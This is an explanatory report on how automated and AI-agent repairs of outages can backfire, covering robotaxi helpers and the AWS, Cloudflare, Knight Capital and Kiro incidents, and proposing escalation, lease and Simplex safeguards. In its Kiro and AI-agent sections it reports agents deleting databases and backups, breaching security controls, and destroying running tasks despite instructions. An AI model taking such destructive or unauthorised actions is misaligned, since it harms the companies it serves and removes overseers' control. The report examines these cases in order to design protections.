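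Waymo says in its letter that its cars, too, are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a helper confirms it. This makes sense because waiting for confirmation could leave a damaged car in fast traffic. But pulling over is safe only if the software can detect when somebody is trapped under the car.

### The missing rates

Cruise's estimate is unusual because companies seldom estimate how often their rescuers or fallbacks do harm. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their helpers intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it was of little use for judging how well the software drives, partly because the software resolves most requests by itself. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that after the blackout, Waymo at first gave the same reason for withholding the number of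 stalled cars. It later shared data on the stops, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many helpers it had for each car on the road.

Cruise was more open after its crash, saying in November 2023 that its cars had a remote assistance session every four to five miles on average. That figure is for software from three years ago, and Waymo says its rate of requests per mile has fallen substantially.

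Judging the helpers would require knowing how often they are wrong as well as how many requests they answer. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and a helper answers one request every 100 miles. Helpers would give 40 wrong answers a week if 99.9% of their answers were correct, and 400 if 99% were. Some wrong answers would make no difference, because the software would reject them or would have made the same mistake without help. Counting disruptions would therefore also require knowing how often an answer changed what the car did, and what the car would have done otherwise. Waymo measures whether its helpers answer correctly and immediately withdraws the certification of any who make a mistake, but it does not publish the results.

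NHTSA asked for some of the missing data on school buses in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which required Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters would give a violation rate, which could be compared for encounters with and without a helper.

The best overall figure is from Waymo, which reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that the software and its helpers together drive safely, and any fair judgement of the failures has to include it. But the figure doesn't separate the helpers' contribution from the software's, and it excludes harm without a crash, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay.

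San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's records also could not fully show how robotaxis had affected its emergency response during the blackout. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a bill, the AV Safety Data Act, that would require companies to report their mileage and unplanned stops. Anyone could then calculate how often robotaxis get stuck, but not how often a helper gives the wrong answer.

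## Outage reports: repairs by engineers, automation and AI agents

Cloud companies publish more about their failures than robotaxi companies do. After a major outage, they often release a timeline of what broke, what the automation did and what the engineers tried. A good timeline can show when a repair made the outage worse, and sometimes when switching the repair off helped.

### Two updaters and an empty address record

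According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an outage in its Northern Virginia region began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Engineers had repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m., and most of the trouble in the next twelve hours came from other systems as they recovered.

The original fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, which returns the addresses of servers that can answer. These servers change constantly, so AWS updates their DNS records automatically. A program called the planner regularly issues a new plan listing the servers, and three copies of another program, the enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates can continue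 if one group fails.

That night, one enactor was unusually slow:

1. The slow enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began updating the records one by one. It made this check only at the start.
2. During the delay, the planner issued many newer plans, and a faster enactor applied one of them to every record.
3. The fast enactor started a clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same moment, the slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one.
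4. The clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address from the record.

The slow enactor acted on outdated information, and the clean-up routine deleted a plan that should no longer have been in use. The missing plan left the system in a state that blocked all further updates, so none of the three copies of the enactor could repair the record, and people had to restore it by hand.

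The engineers took 50 minutes to trace the outage to DNS, and they had to restore some of their own repair tools before they could finish. Meanwhile, customers could not open support cases. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information was sending it invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to handle a missing response from that system, but not an invalid one.

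### Recovery work that caused an overload

DynamoDB's recovery set off the next failure. AWS rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. A management system holds a lease on each physical machine and must check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring during the outage. Virtual servers already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

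The recovery itself triggered a self-sustaining overload. At 2:25 a.m. the management system began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout queued another attempt.

AWS had no procedure for this situation. The engineers tried several measures, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the management system. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again. Limiting incoming work prevented a rush of requests like the one that followed the restart in the web shop.

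AWS does not describe what its engineers tried before 4:14, or say whether any of it made the overload worse. Even a detailed timeline can thus leave out the unsuccessful repairs, which readers would need to judge how often a rescue backfires.

### False alarms that removed working servers

New virtual servers could now start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed to communicate. AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers, have a safeguard that regularly tests them and the servers behind them and stops sending traffic to any that fail. The safeguard was now testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. As a result, healthy equipment failed one test and passed the next, so the safeguard kept removing it and putting it back.

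The constant changes overloaded and slowed the testing system. The delays triggered a larger safeguard, automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres. Failover is useful when a group has failed, but here it took working capacity out of service.

Suppose the web shop has twelve servers, four in each of three groups of data centres, and needs seven of them on a busy evening. If one group fails, the remaining eight servers are enough. But if false alarms take two groups out of service, the remaining four are overloaded, even though all twelve servers work.

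At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off automatic failover for the load balancers. All the healthy capacity came back into service, which ended the connection errors. The errors stopped even though the network delays behind the false alarms lasted another hour, which is strong evidence that automatic failover was causing the errors. Switching it off also carried a risk, because until 2:09 p.m. the load balancers would not have moved traffic automatically if a group of data centres had really failed.

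Other automatic repairs went wrong because they needed new servers. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, replaces a machine if its security credentials expire. During the outage, it began replacing machines when no new ones could start. The affected databases got stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 26 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB's address record.

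Engineers ended every main stage of this outage by restoring the address record, limiting the management system's work and restarting it, reducing the load on the network system, and switching off failover. This shows that they needed the power to override the automation. It does not show that people are generally better than automation at repairing AWS, because quick automatic repairs rarely lead to a public report. Afterwards, AWS disabled the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

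### Cloudflare's killswitch

Two months later, Cloudflare caused an outage with a control designed to limit damage. The company handles traffic for many websites and blocks malicious requests before they arrive. In early December 2025, its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. To inspect more of each request, they raised the amount Cloudflare's software could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they introduced this change gradually.

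An internal tool for testing new security rules could not handle the larger size. The engineers did not need the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling rules that cause problems. The command went through a system that updates every server within seconds.

Cloudflare had used the killswitch in several earlier incidents, and its engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the rule's results and hit an error because there were none. This bug had gone unnoticed for years.

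From 08:47 UTC on 5 December, websites that used an older version of Cloudflare's software and its standard security rules returned errors for nearly every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. The engineers reversed the change, and service returned to normal at 09:12.

If the engineers had left the testing tool broken, customers would have lost nothing, because the tool had no effect on customer traffic. The React flaw was urgent, but the engineers could have waited to turn off the tool.

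The killswitch command reached the whole network in about a minute, and so did its reversal. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, so it spent most of the 25-minute outage finding the fault and undoing it. A slower system would have harmed fewer customers before somebody noticed the errors, but it would also have taken longer to switch off a rule that was itself harming customers.

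Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November after another security-related change spread through its whole network. It had planned to release such changes in stages but had not finished the work by 5 December.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Undoing a recent change ended the Cloudflare outage, but in 2012 it made things worse for Knight Capital, a US stockbroker. Knight had written new code for the software that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The SEC, the US markets regulator, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a technician copied the code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one.

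The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. The new code also reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading began on 1 August 2012, seven servers handled the new type of order correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent orders without stopping.

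Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began producing the same errors as the eighth. If the eight servers received similar shares of the orders, the repair raised the share of mishandled orders from about one in eight to all of them.

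In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and left the company with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that removing the new code had worsened the problem, but its order does not give the time of the removal, so nobody can calculate from it how much of the loss the repair caused. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the order. SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million.

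Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had started on the day that Knight first used it. The engineers had assumed that the previous version was safe, but it was safe only as long as no order arrived with the reused setting. *AI in SRE*, by Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a related problem. If a team makes dozens of changes in quick succession, reverting to an earlier version to undo one of them may also remove important bug fixes and security patches.

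Disconnecting the software from the market would have stopped the orders before anyone had diagnosed the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Senior staff had seen an unusually large number of shares building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not stop the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

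Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because of a disaster recovery exercise. It used test data for the exercise over a weekend, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data on Monday morning.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American institutions had outages within about a week. Microsoft customers lost access to their email, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off nationwide, and customers had trouble using several large banks. Some politicians and executives blamed hurried security patches, which are repairs to software. If they are right, the repairs caused new harm.

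AI models now find security flaws very quickly, and companies are rushing to fix the flaws before attackers can use them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. A security executive told her that people in his field do not always have time to test every update fully.

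The evidence that such patches caused the outages is mostly second-hand. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress the same thing. Neither account, as she relays it, identifies a patch or explains what it broke.

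Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, writes that most of the outages have been attributed to patching, but none of the institutions' own explanations she lists mentions it. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, which could have come from a patch. United Airlines, which briefly delayed flights, cited a technology problem. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment.

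Microsoft's outage is the best documented, and its published cause was a dormant defect rather than a hurried repair that week. The outage began on 12 November and affected customers for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the defect to an update from four months earlier. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) explains that the defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. A combination of three ordinary conditions exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams service had moved to the affected servers, and North American demand was at its peak.

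An automatic safeguard may have made Microsoft's outage worse. When servers stopped responding, the service redirected their traffic to other servers. This usually helps when one server fails, but heavy load triggered this failure, so the extra traffic could make other servers with the same defect fail too. Walker similarly describes servers becoming overwhelmed as they tried to recover. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a system for containing the damage also failed.

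The outages may also have been less of a pattern than they seemed. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But it had recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common.

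Applying a patch may have been the right decision even if it caused an outage. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. Suppose a bank applies 1,000 patches without full testing, and ten of them cause outages that cost $1 million each. If attackers would otherwise have broken in once and caused $50 million of damage, patching saves the bank $40 million. Suppose also that two days of testing would have prevented nine of the ten outages but left a 2% chance of the same break-in during those days. Testing first would then have been better than patching immediately, because the expected cost would have fallen from $10 million to $2 million.

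### Kiro and the deleted database

AI agents can now make some of these repairs themselves. The most disputed example is the December 2025 outage involving Amazon's Kiro agent.

The *Financial Times* first reported the story, citing people familiar with the events. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's central claim, that Kiro decided on its own to delete and recreate its working environment. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of the newspaper's sources, who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The newspaper attributed at least two outages to Amazon's AI tools, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

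Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. It said the outage affected one service, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption and that the alleged second outage never happened. Amazon argued that a person or any other developer tool could have caused the same problem with the same permissions.

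Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because Kiro chose a repair that involved a deletion and its permissions allowed it to carry that out. Amazon's reply does not mention the deletion. We would need to know how often engineers with the same permissions would have chosen such a drastic repair for the same fault to tell how much the use of an AI agent mattered, and Amazon has not given that comparison. Amazon also made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it did not think correcting one role was enough.

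Narrower permissions would have limited the damage whichever explanation is right. They would have stopped a careless engineer as well as an agent. They would not have improved the agent's diagnosis, though, and an agent needs fairly broad permissions to repair a serious fault.

An AI tool can also contribute to an outage even if it has no permission to change live systems. Responding to another *Financial Times* report, about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and said that none of the outages under discussion involved code written by AI. It did not say whether the engineer was repairing something at the time.

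In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in nine seconds. A human overseer could have prevented the loss only by refusing permission beforehand. By comparison, Cloudflare took three minutes just to declare an incident, even with automatic alerts.

Backups normally protect a company from this kind of mistake, but here the agent had access to both the database and its backups, and deleted both. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, a rollback still worked. The harm depended on what each agent could access as well as on how badly it had judged the situation.

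### AI agents as first responders

Many software companies have engineers take turns being on call, so an alarm can wake them at any hour to deal with a fault. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, the software engineer Boris Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should respond first instead. He says companies designed the present system around a shortage of human attention, so they set alarms to go off only for fairly serious problems. He argues that an agent could investigate thousands of small warning signs and catch some problems before they became outages.

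In Tane's system, an agent investigates each alarm, dismisses false ones and fixes what it can. When it encounters something new, it calls an engineer and provides the evidence it has gathered. Many of its fixes would be code changes that an engineer approves or rejects. Tane is building a product that works this way, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

Some large companies already use AI agents for part of their incident response. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's AI Operator, which investigates alarms and has run on thousands of incidents. It can resolve minor incidents by itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical ones. Anthropic uses its model Claude as the first responder when the systems that build and test its software fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a median of 14 minutes from the start of an incident to Claude's first analysis. Claude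 most often proposes a code change, which the on-call engineer can review and deploy.

The evidence for these systems is stronger for diagnosis than for repair. In a controlled comparison at Google, a tool that suggests a likely cause to engineers shortened the average time to deal with an incident by 10%. Another tool, which gathers the relevant data for engineers, was associated with a reduction of about 44%. Both leave the repair to people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often AI Operator's repairs succeed or cause harm. They describe an incident that it misdiagnosed and failed to fix, and they list accidentally amplifying a problem among the main risks of using AI in live systems. Anthropic's example also involves relatively low stakes, since a failure in its testing systems mainly delays its own engineers.

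Tane suggests that companies start with a two-week trial in which an agent can only read data. The agent posts its diagnosis of a frequent alarm before any engineer looks at the alarm, and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a different conclusion. This is a safe way to begin, but automation bias could make the agent look better than it is, because engineers will have read its diagnosis before forming their own. The test would be fairer if they wrote down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's. The trial also cannot measure how often the agent's repairs would do harm, because the agent makes none.

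Hochstein's August 2026 forecast that agents' failed repairs will make some outages worse was partly a reply to Tane. He argues that an agent must be complex to handle a wide range of faults, and that this complexity makes the agent harder for people to predict. He expects the problem to grow as models improve, because a more capable agent will not necessarily behave more like a human colleague. He cites a security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals by breaking through security controls, which a sensible employee would not have done. Engineers called in after a failed repair would therefore have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent itself.

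Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise when it cannot fix a fault. Tane relies on the agent to call an engineer in that case, while Hochstein worries that it will keep trying. Google's system escalates when it cannot identify a cause or when the situation is outside its safe limits. An agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis might not meet either condition. If a repair by AI Operator does not clear the alarm, the system investigates again and looks for another repair. This is useful after a near miss, but it could also lead to the repeated attempts that Hochstein fears. Google's engineers can pause all such actions at once, so they could at least take control without the agents interfering.

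Requiring approval for every code change would reduce the danger but also limit what an agent could do in an emergency. Engineers ended the main stages of the AWS outage by restoring a record, limiting incoming work, restarting machines and switching off a safeguard, none of which changed the code. To end a similar outage, an agent would need permission to do such things directly, and several of them would be harmful in the wrong circumstances.

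Approval also protects a company only if the engineer understands the proposed repair. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, who heads the monitoring company OneUptime, says he would now let an agent take the first call but would not have six months earlier. His 22 engineers release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. to approve a fix to code they haven't read may have little basis for refusing it. The programme's host, Darin Pope, doubts that agents will release fixes without any human involvement in the next few years.

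Hochstein does not cite an outage in which his scenario has happened, and none of the outages described here involved one AI agent making another's failure worse. The closest case is Kiro, an agent whose attempted repair reportedly caused an outage, but its task was to fix a bug, not to rescue another agent.

Tane and Hochstein could both be right. Suppose an agent shortens 450 minor incidents a year by 20 minutes each, saving 150 hours, but occasionally makes a major outage ten hours longer. If a minor incident affects 1% of customers and a major outage affects all of them, the yearly saving equals only 1.5 hours of a major outage. The agent would then do more harm than good if it prolonged a major outage more than about once every seven years. A company that tried it for one year would probably see only the savings.

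## How to design escalation, handoff and intervention

A company that lets AI agents make repairs must set its emergency rules in advance, because nobody has time to debate them during an outage. They must cover when an agent calls for help, who controls the system, what a new controller needs to know and which repairs that controller may make.

There is little evidence on how well such rules work in practice. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, found that most evidence on reliable agent applications comes from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of such applications in production, apart from studies of agents that operate clouds. Most published results therefore show that a mechanism can work but give little evidence of how much harm it prevents in real use.

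### When an agent should call for help

Google's AI Operator relies partly on its own judgement to decide when to escalate, which fails if it is confident in a wrong diagnosis. The web shop therefore also needs triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement:

- Customers' requests fail or slow down beyond a set limit.
- A repair has not helped within a set time.
- The agent has used up its permitted attempts.
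- The agent is about to do something that nobody could undo.

The number of attempts an agent gets before escalation can greatly affect how many faults it fixes. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a team of AI agents on 13 simulated cloud failures. The agents' first repair plan fixed two of them, but with up to nine retries they fixed nine. A rule that called an engineer after one failed repair would have handed over seven faults that the agents could fix. The agents could keep trying because the system undid each failed repair before the next attempt. Where nobody can undo a failed repair, even one attempt may be too many.

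Every trigger also produces false alarms, and too many cause alarm fatigue. The shop can accept more false alarms before an irreversible step than about a slow report.

### How long to wait for self-recovery

Many faults clear without help, so the backup agent needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *I* be the expected cost of intervening, *L* the harm done by one more minute of waiting, and *q* the chance that the system recovers by itself in that minute. Intervening now costs *I*. Waiting a minute and then intervening only if necessary costs *L* + (1 − *q*)·*I*. Waiting is cheaper when:

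q·I > L

Suppose a stalled query costs the shop £100 a minute and a restart costs £6,000 in lost orders. If half of such queries finish within the next minute, waiting that minute costs £100 and saves £3,000 on average. If only 1% finish, waiting saves only £60 on average, so the backup agent should act.

The shop can estimate *q* from its logs. The estimate should depend on how long the fault has lasted, because faults that clear easily tend to clear early, as did most of the self-corrected errors in Duan and colleagues' study.

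If an automatic restart is already under way and usually works, a second rescuer should let it finish, because an AI rescuer needs time to choose an action. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) compared AI-assisted repair with Kubernetes, widely used software that automatically restarts failed services. For services that did not receive outside traffic directly, Kubernetes took about 10 seconds and AI-assisted repair about 23, including 13 for the language model to decide what to do. For services that did, the two methods took about the same time (75 and 73 seconds). The comparison covered only 15 incidents and used GPT-4, and a faster model would narrow the gap.

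The formula can mislead when a fault is about to become much worse. In the web shop, an overload may sustain itself once retries raise the load by 20%. As the load approaches that point, *L* has to include the chance of a long outage, so the waiting rule needs a load limit as well as a time limit.

### Keeping helpers available

Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco blackout showed that one shared cause can overwhelm a team that is large enough on ordinary days. Grouping related requests is often better than adding staff. Suppose 60 agents lose contact with the same payment provider, and each asks for help that takes five minutes. Two engineers would need two and a half hours to answer them one by one. If the system groups the requests, an engineer can diagnose the fault once and send one instruction to all 60 agents. The grouped request should still list every agent, in case one has a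 different fault.

The remaining requests should not simply go in order of arrival. A better order, which minimises the total cost of waiting in simple queues, ranks them by:

priority = cost of each minute's delay ÷ minutes needed to help

Suppose an engineer has to help two stuck agents. One is working on a newsletter, where each minute of delay costs £1 and the fix takes ten minutes. The other is working on checkout, where each minute of delay costs £500 and the fix takes five minutes. Fixing the newsletter first delays checkout by ten minutes, which costs £5,000, while fixing checkout first delays the newsletter by five minutes, which costs £5.

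Helpers who respond also need working tools. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after two outages that autumn, says that the company's security systems had kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Some customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. The company promised to remove such dependencies, review its emergency access and rehearse it more often. Emergency access is itself a risk, because an attacker or a careless user could do harm with an account that bypasses normal controls.

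### What an agent does while nobody answers

A system should never treat a lack of response as approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends that a step that times out fail visibly and that any work depending on it stay blocked. If the software treats the timeout as a success, later steps may start without the work they need.

While the agent waits for help, it can collect more information, keep the system in a safe state and call the next person on the list. It should not start anything irreversible. Each request for help needs a time limit and a default action that the designers chose beforehand. The agent should also tell other rescuers whether anyone has accepted the request, so that they don't hold back because they wrongly assume an engineer is responding.

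### One controller at a time

Once help arrives, two parties may try to control the same system. A *lease* prevents some of these conflicts by giving one controller the right to act for a limited time. The controller renews the lease while it works. If it stops renewing, the lease expires and another controller can take over.

But an expired lease does not show that the old controller has stopped. A program may freeze, lose its lease, then wake up and finish what it was doing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding a number to the right to act, which goes up each time control changes hands. Engineers often call this a fencing token. Suppose the primary agent is moving £500 between two accounts:

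1. The primary agent holds token 41. It takes £500 from the first account and stalls.
2. Its lease expires. The control service tells the account system to accept only token 42 from now on, then gives that token to the backup agent.
3. The backup agent checks both accounts and pays £500 into the second.
4. The primary agent wakes up and tries to pay in £500 using token 41. The account system rejects the payment.

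The account system must receive token 42 before the backup agent checks the accounts. Otherwise the primary agent's late payment could arrive just after the check, and the backup agent would pay again.

The account system must also check the number. A scheduler that checks it when assigning the work cannot stop an order that arrives late. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the system storing the address record would have rejected the outdated plan if it had compared plan numbers at the moment of each update.

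Google's lock service Chubby used numbers of this kind two decades ago, so the method is well established. It requires every system a controller can change to store and check the number. An outside payment provider may not support this, but many providers accept a unique label for each payment and ignore a second request with the same label. The number also establishes only who may act, so the backup agent can hold the right number and still choose the wrong repair.

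### How well leases protect working tasks

A rescuer may also need a file or network connection that another healthy task is using. In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models on 60 such conflicts each. When instructed to preserve the existing task, the models still destroyed it in 73.3% of cases. The researchers then placed an ordinary program between the model and the system to check who held the lease on the resource. With this check, the models destroyed no existing tasks and completed 91.7% of the new ones, compared with 95.0% under the instruction alone. In most cases the program offered them a safe alternative, such as a different file.

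Two simpler safeguards did much worse. A ban on destructive commands protected every existing task, but the models then completed only about 11% of the new ones. A lock that made requests take turns gave no protection, because a model could wait its turn and then destroy the other task. The models had only 0.6 and 2 billion parameters and chose from fixed lists of actions, so a stronger agent could behave differently. But the program provided the protection without relying on the model's judgement.

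Leases had a weakness in these tests too, because the program let a newcomer destroy a healthy task that had failed to renew its lease. A longer lease makes this less likely but leaves the system without a controller for longer after a real crash. A short lease can interrupt slow work. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a document-sharing system for agents, which discarded a valid change if the model took longer than the default 30-second lease to write it. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking the lease holder's health before taking over. For the web shop, renewal should also depend on progress, because a separate timer could keep renewing the lease of an agent that is running but stuck.

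Only the controller needs permission to change things. In STRATUS, the agents that detect and diagnose faults can only read data, while the agents that repair and undo take turns acting. An engineer must be able to take control from any of them. Google's emergency controls let engineers pause repairs under way, block new agent actions, or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval. If two rescuers can still give conflicting orders, the designers need a rule for which order takes precedence, like the one for pilots who receive a collision-avoidance order.

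### What to pass on in a handoff

The five parts of I-PASS, the hospital handoff method, are a good starting point for agent handoffs. But a failing agent may be wrong about what has happened, so its handoff record should separate what it observed from what it guessed. The record should also list failed repairs and what they changed.

| What to pass on | Example from the web shop |
|---|---|
| Goal and binding rules | Restore checkout; do not restart the database without approval |
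| Current state, with the source and time of each reading | One slow query running, from the agent's log at 8:01 |
| Finished and unfinished work | Two of three stock updates complete |
| Failed repairs and their effects | Four retries of the query; effects unknown |
| Suspected cause, marked as unconfirmed | The query may be reading every past order |
| How long the current state will stay safe | Until requests arrive faster than the database can answer them |

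Failed repairs belong in the record because the next controller might otherwise repeat them, and because they may have changed the system so that the obvious repair no longer works. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, for example, took off without a record of earlier failed repairs.

The receiver should compare the record with the system itself, then state what it believes is finished, what remains and what it will do first. Ordinary software can check that plan for repeated or missing steps, as Deng and colleagues' handoff system did. When possible, the receiver should confirm before taking control. If the old controller is doing damage, it should be stopped before any of these steps.

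A long explanation of a wrong diagnosis can mislead the next agent, so it is not always best to pass on everything. One compromise is to put the readings and actions first and keep the previous agent's reasoning in a separate file. Google's AI Operator posts its entire investigation where the engineer can read it, so the engineer doesn't have to start from scratch. But an engineer working at 3 a.m. will still need a short summary first.

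The handoff also takes time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system that gathers evidence for engineers before an alarm reaches them. It has a limit of about two minutes because any delay is harmful. A handoff between agents needs a similar limit, after which the receiver works with the information it has and takes only cautious steps.

### Choosing a safe state

An agent can safely stop while editing its own copy of some files, but not halfway through a transfer between two accounts. The designer therefore has to choose a safe state for each stage of the task. The agent can stop before the withdrawal, but after it somebody has to complete the transfer or return the money. If one database holds both accounts, it can make the withdrawal and the deposit together or not at all, which removes the dangerous stage.

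A live service often has a safe state between normal operation and a full stop, such as accepting fewer requests or showing prices without taking orders. In November 2025, Cloudflare's bot-detection system received a bad file and crashed, which stopped traffic to customers' websites. *Code Orange* says the system should have returned to tested default settings and, if it still failed, Cloudflare should have let traffic through with a rough classification. Letting traffic through is sensible for bot detection, where a mistake lets in some unwanted visitors, but a bank might prefer to pause payments if its fraud checks fail.

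The safe state can also depend on circumstances. For example, a stopped robotaxi should sometimes stay put and sometimes move aside. If the software cannot reliably tell which is right, the designer has to decide which mistake would be worse.

### The Simplex architecture

In some systems, engineers can calculate the last moment at which a rescue will still work. The computer scientist Lui Sha built a design around this idea, which he described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The Simplex architecture has three parts:

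- A complex controller does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can keep the system safe.
- A decision module checks the system many times a second and switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible.

The simple controller can recover the system only from certain conditions, which together make up its *recovery region*. Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse vehicle towards a wall at its top speed of 10 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second:

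braking distance = 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres

If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the vehicle can travel another metre before the next check. The module therefore has to start braking when the wall is less than 11 metres away. If it let the vehicle continue at 10.5 metres, the next check would come at 9.5 metres, too late to stop.

The decision module doesn't need a diagnosis of why the AI system is driving at the wall, so it is useful against faults that nobody predicted. The simple controller is also less likely to share the complex controller's faults than a second copy of the complex controller would be. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

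But the guarantee depends on correct measurements and a correct model of the vehicle. On a wet floor, the brakes might need 15 metres. A decision module that relied on one faulty sensor could also take over when nothing was wrong, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Switching earlier leaves more room for error but interrupts more runs that would have ended well. The break-even formula can show whether switching earlier is worthwhile.

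Software services rarely have an exact recovery region. The web shop can approximate one with a load limiter, a simple program that rejects requests before the queue grows out of control. The limiter works without a diagnosis or a language model, and engineers can test it thoroughly.

### Limiting the available repairs

A repair agent with full access can choose a much larger repair than the fault requires. In records from Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service typically affected eight services and, in the worst case, 177. He therefore limited agents to seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, moving traffic away from it or limiting its requests. Each action had a defined way to repeat, reverse or compensate for it. A small trusted program checked that the agent was acting on the right services and blocked irreversible actions unless a person approved them.

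In tests on a simulated social network, agents with unrestricted tools did harm in 27 of 30 incidents, while agents limited to the seven actions did harm in none of 30. A repair counted as harmful if it made the service at least 10% worse for more than 30 seconds. With only 30 incidents, the true rate for the limited agents could still be as high as 12%.

A permitted action can also be wrong for the situation. In Bindschaedler's separate simulation, which used more pessimistic assumptions, the limited agents did harm in 24% of incidents. Adding an AI reviewer cut this to 4%. The approach also depends on an accurate map of how services are connected. When the system recorded only half of the requests, the map included 46% of the connections.

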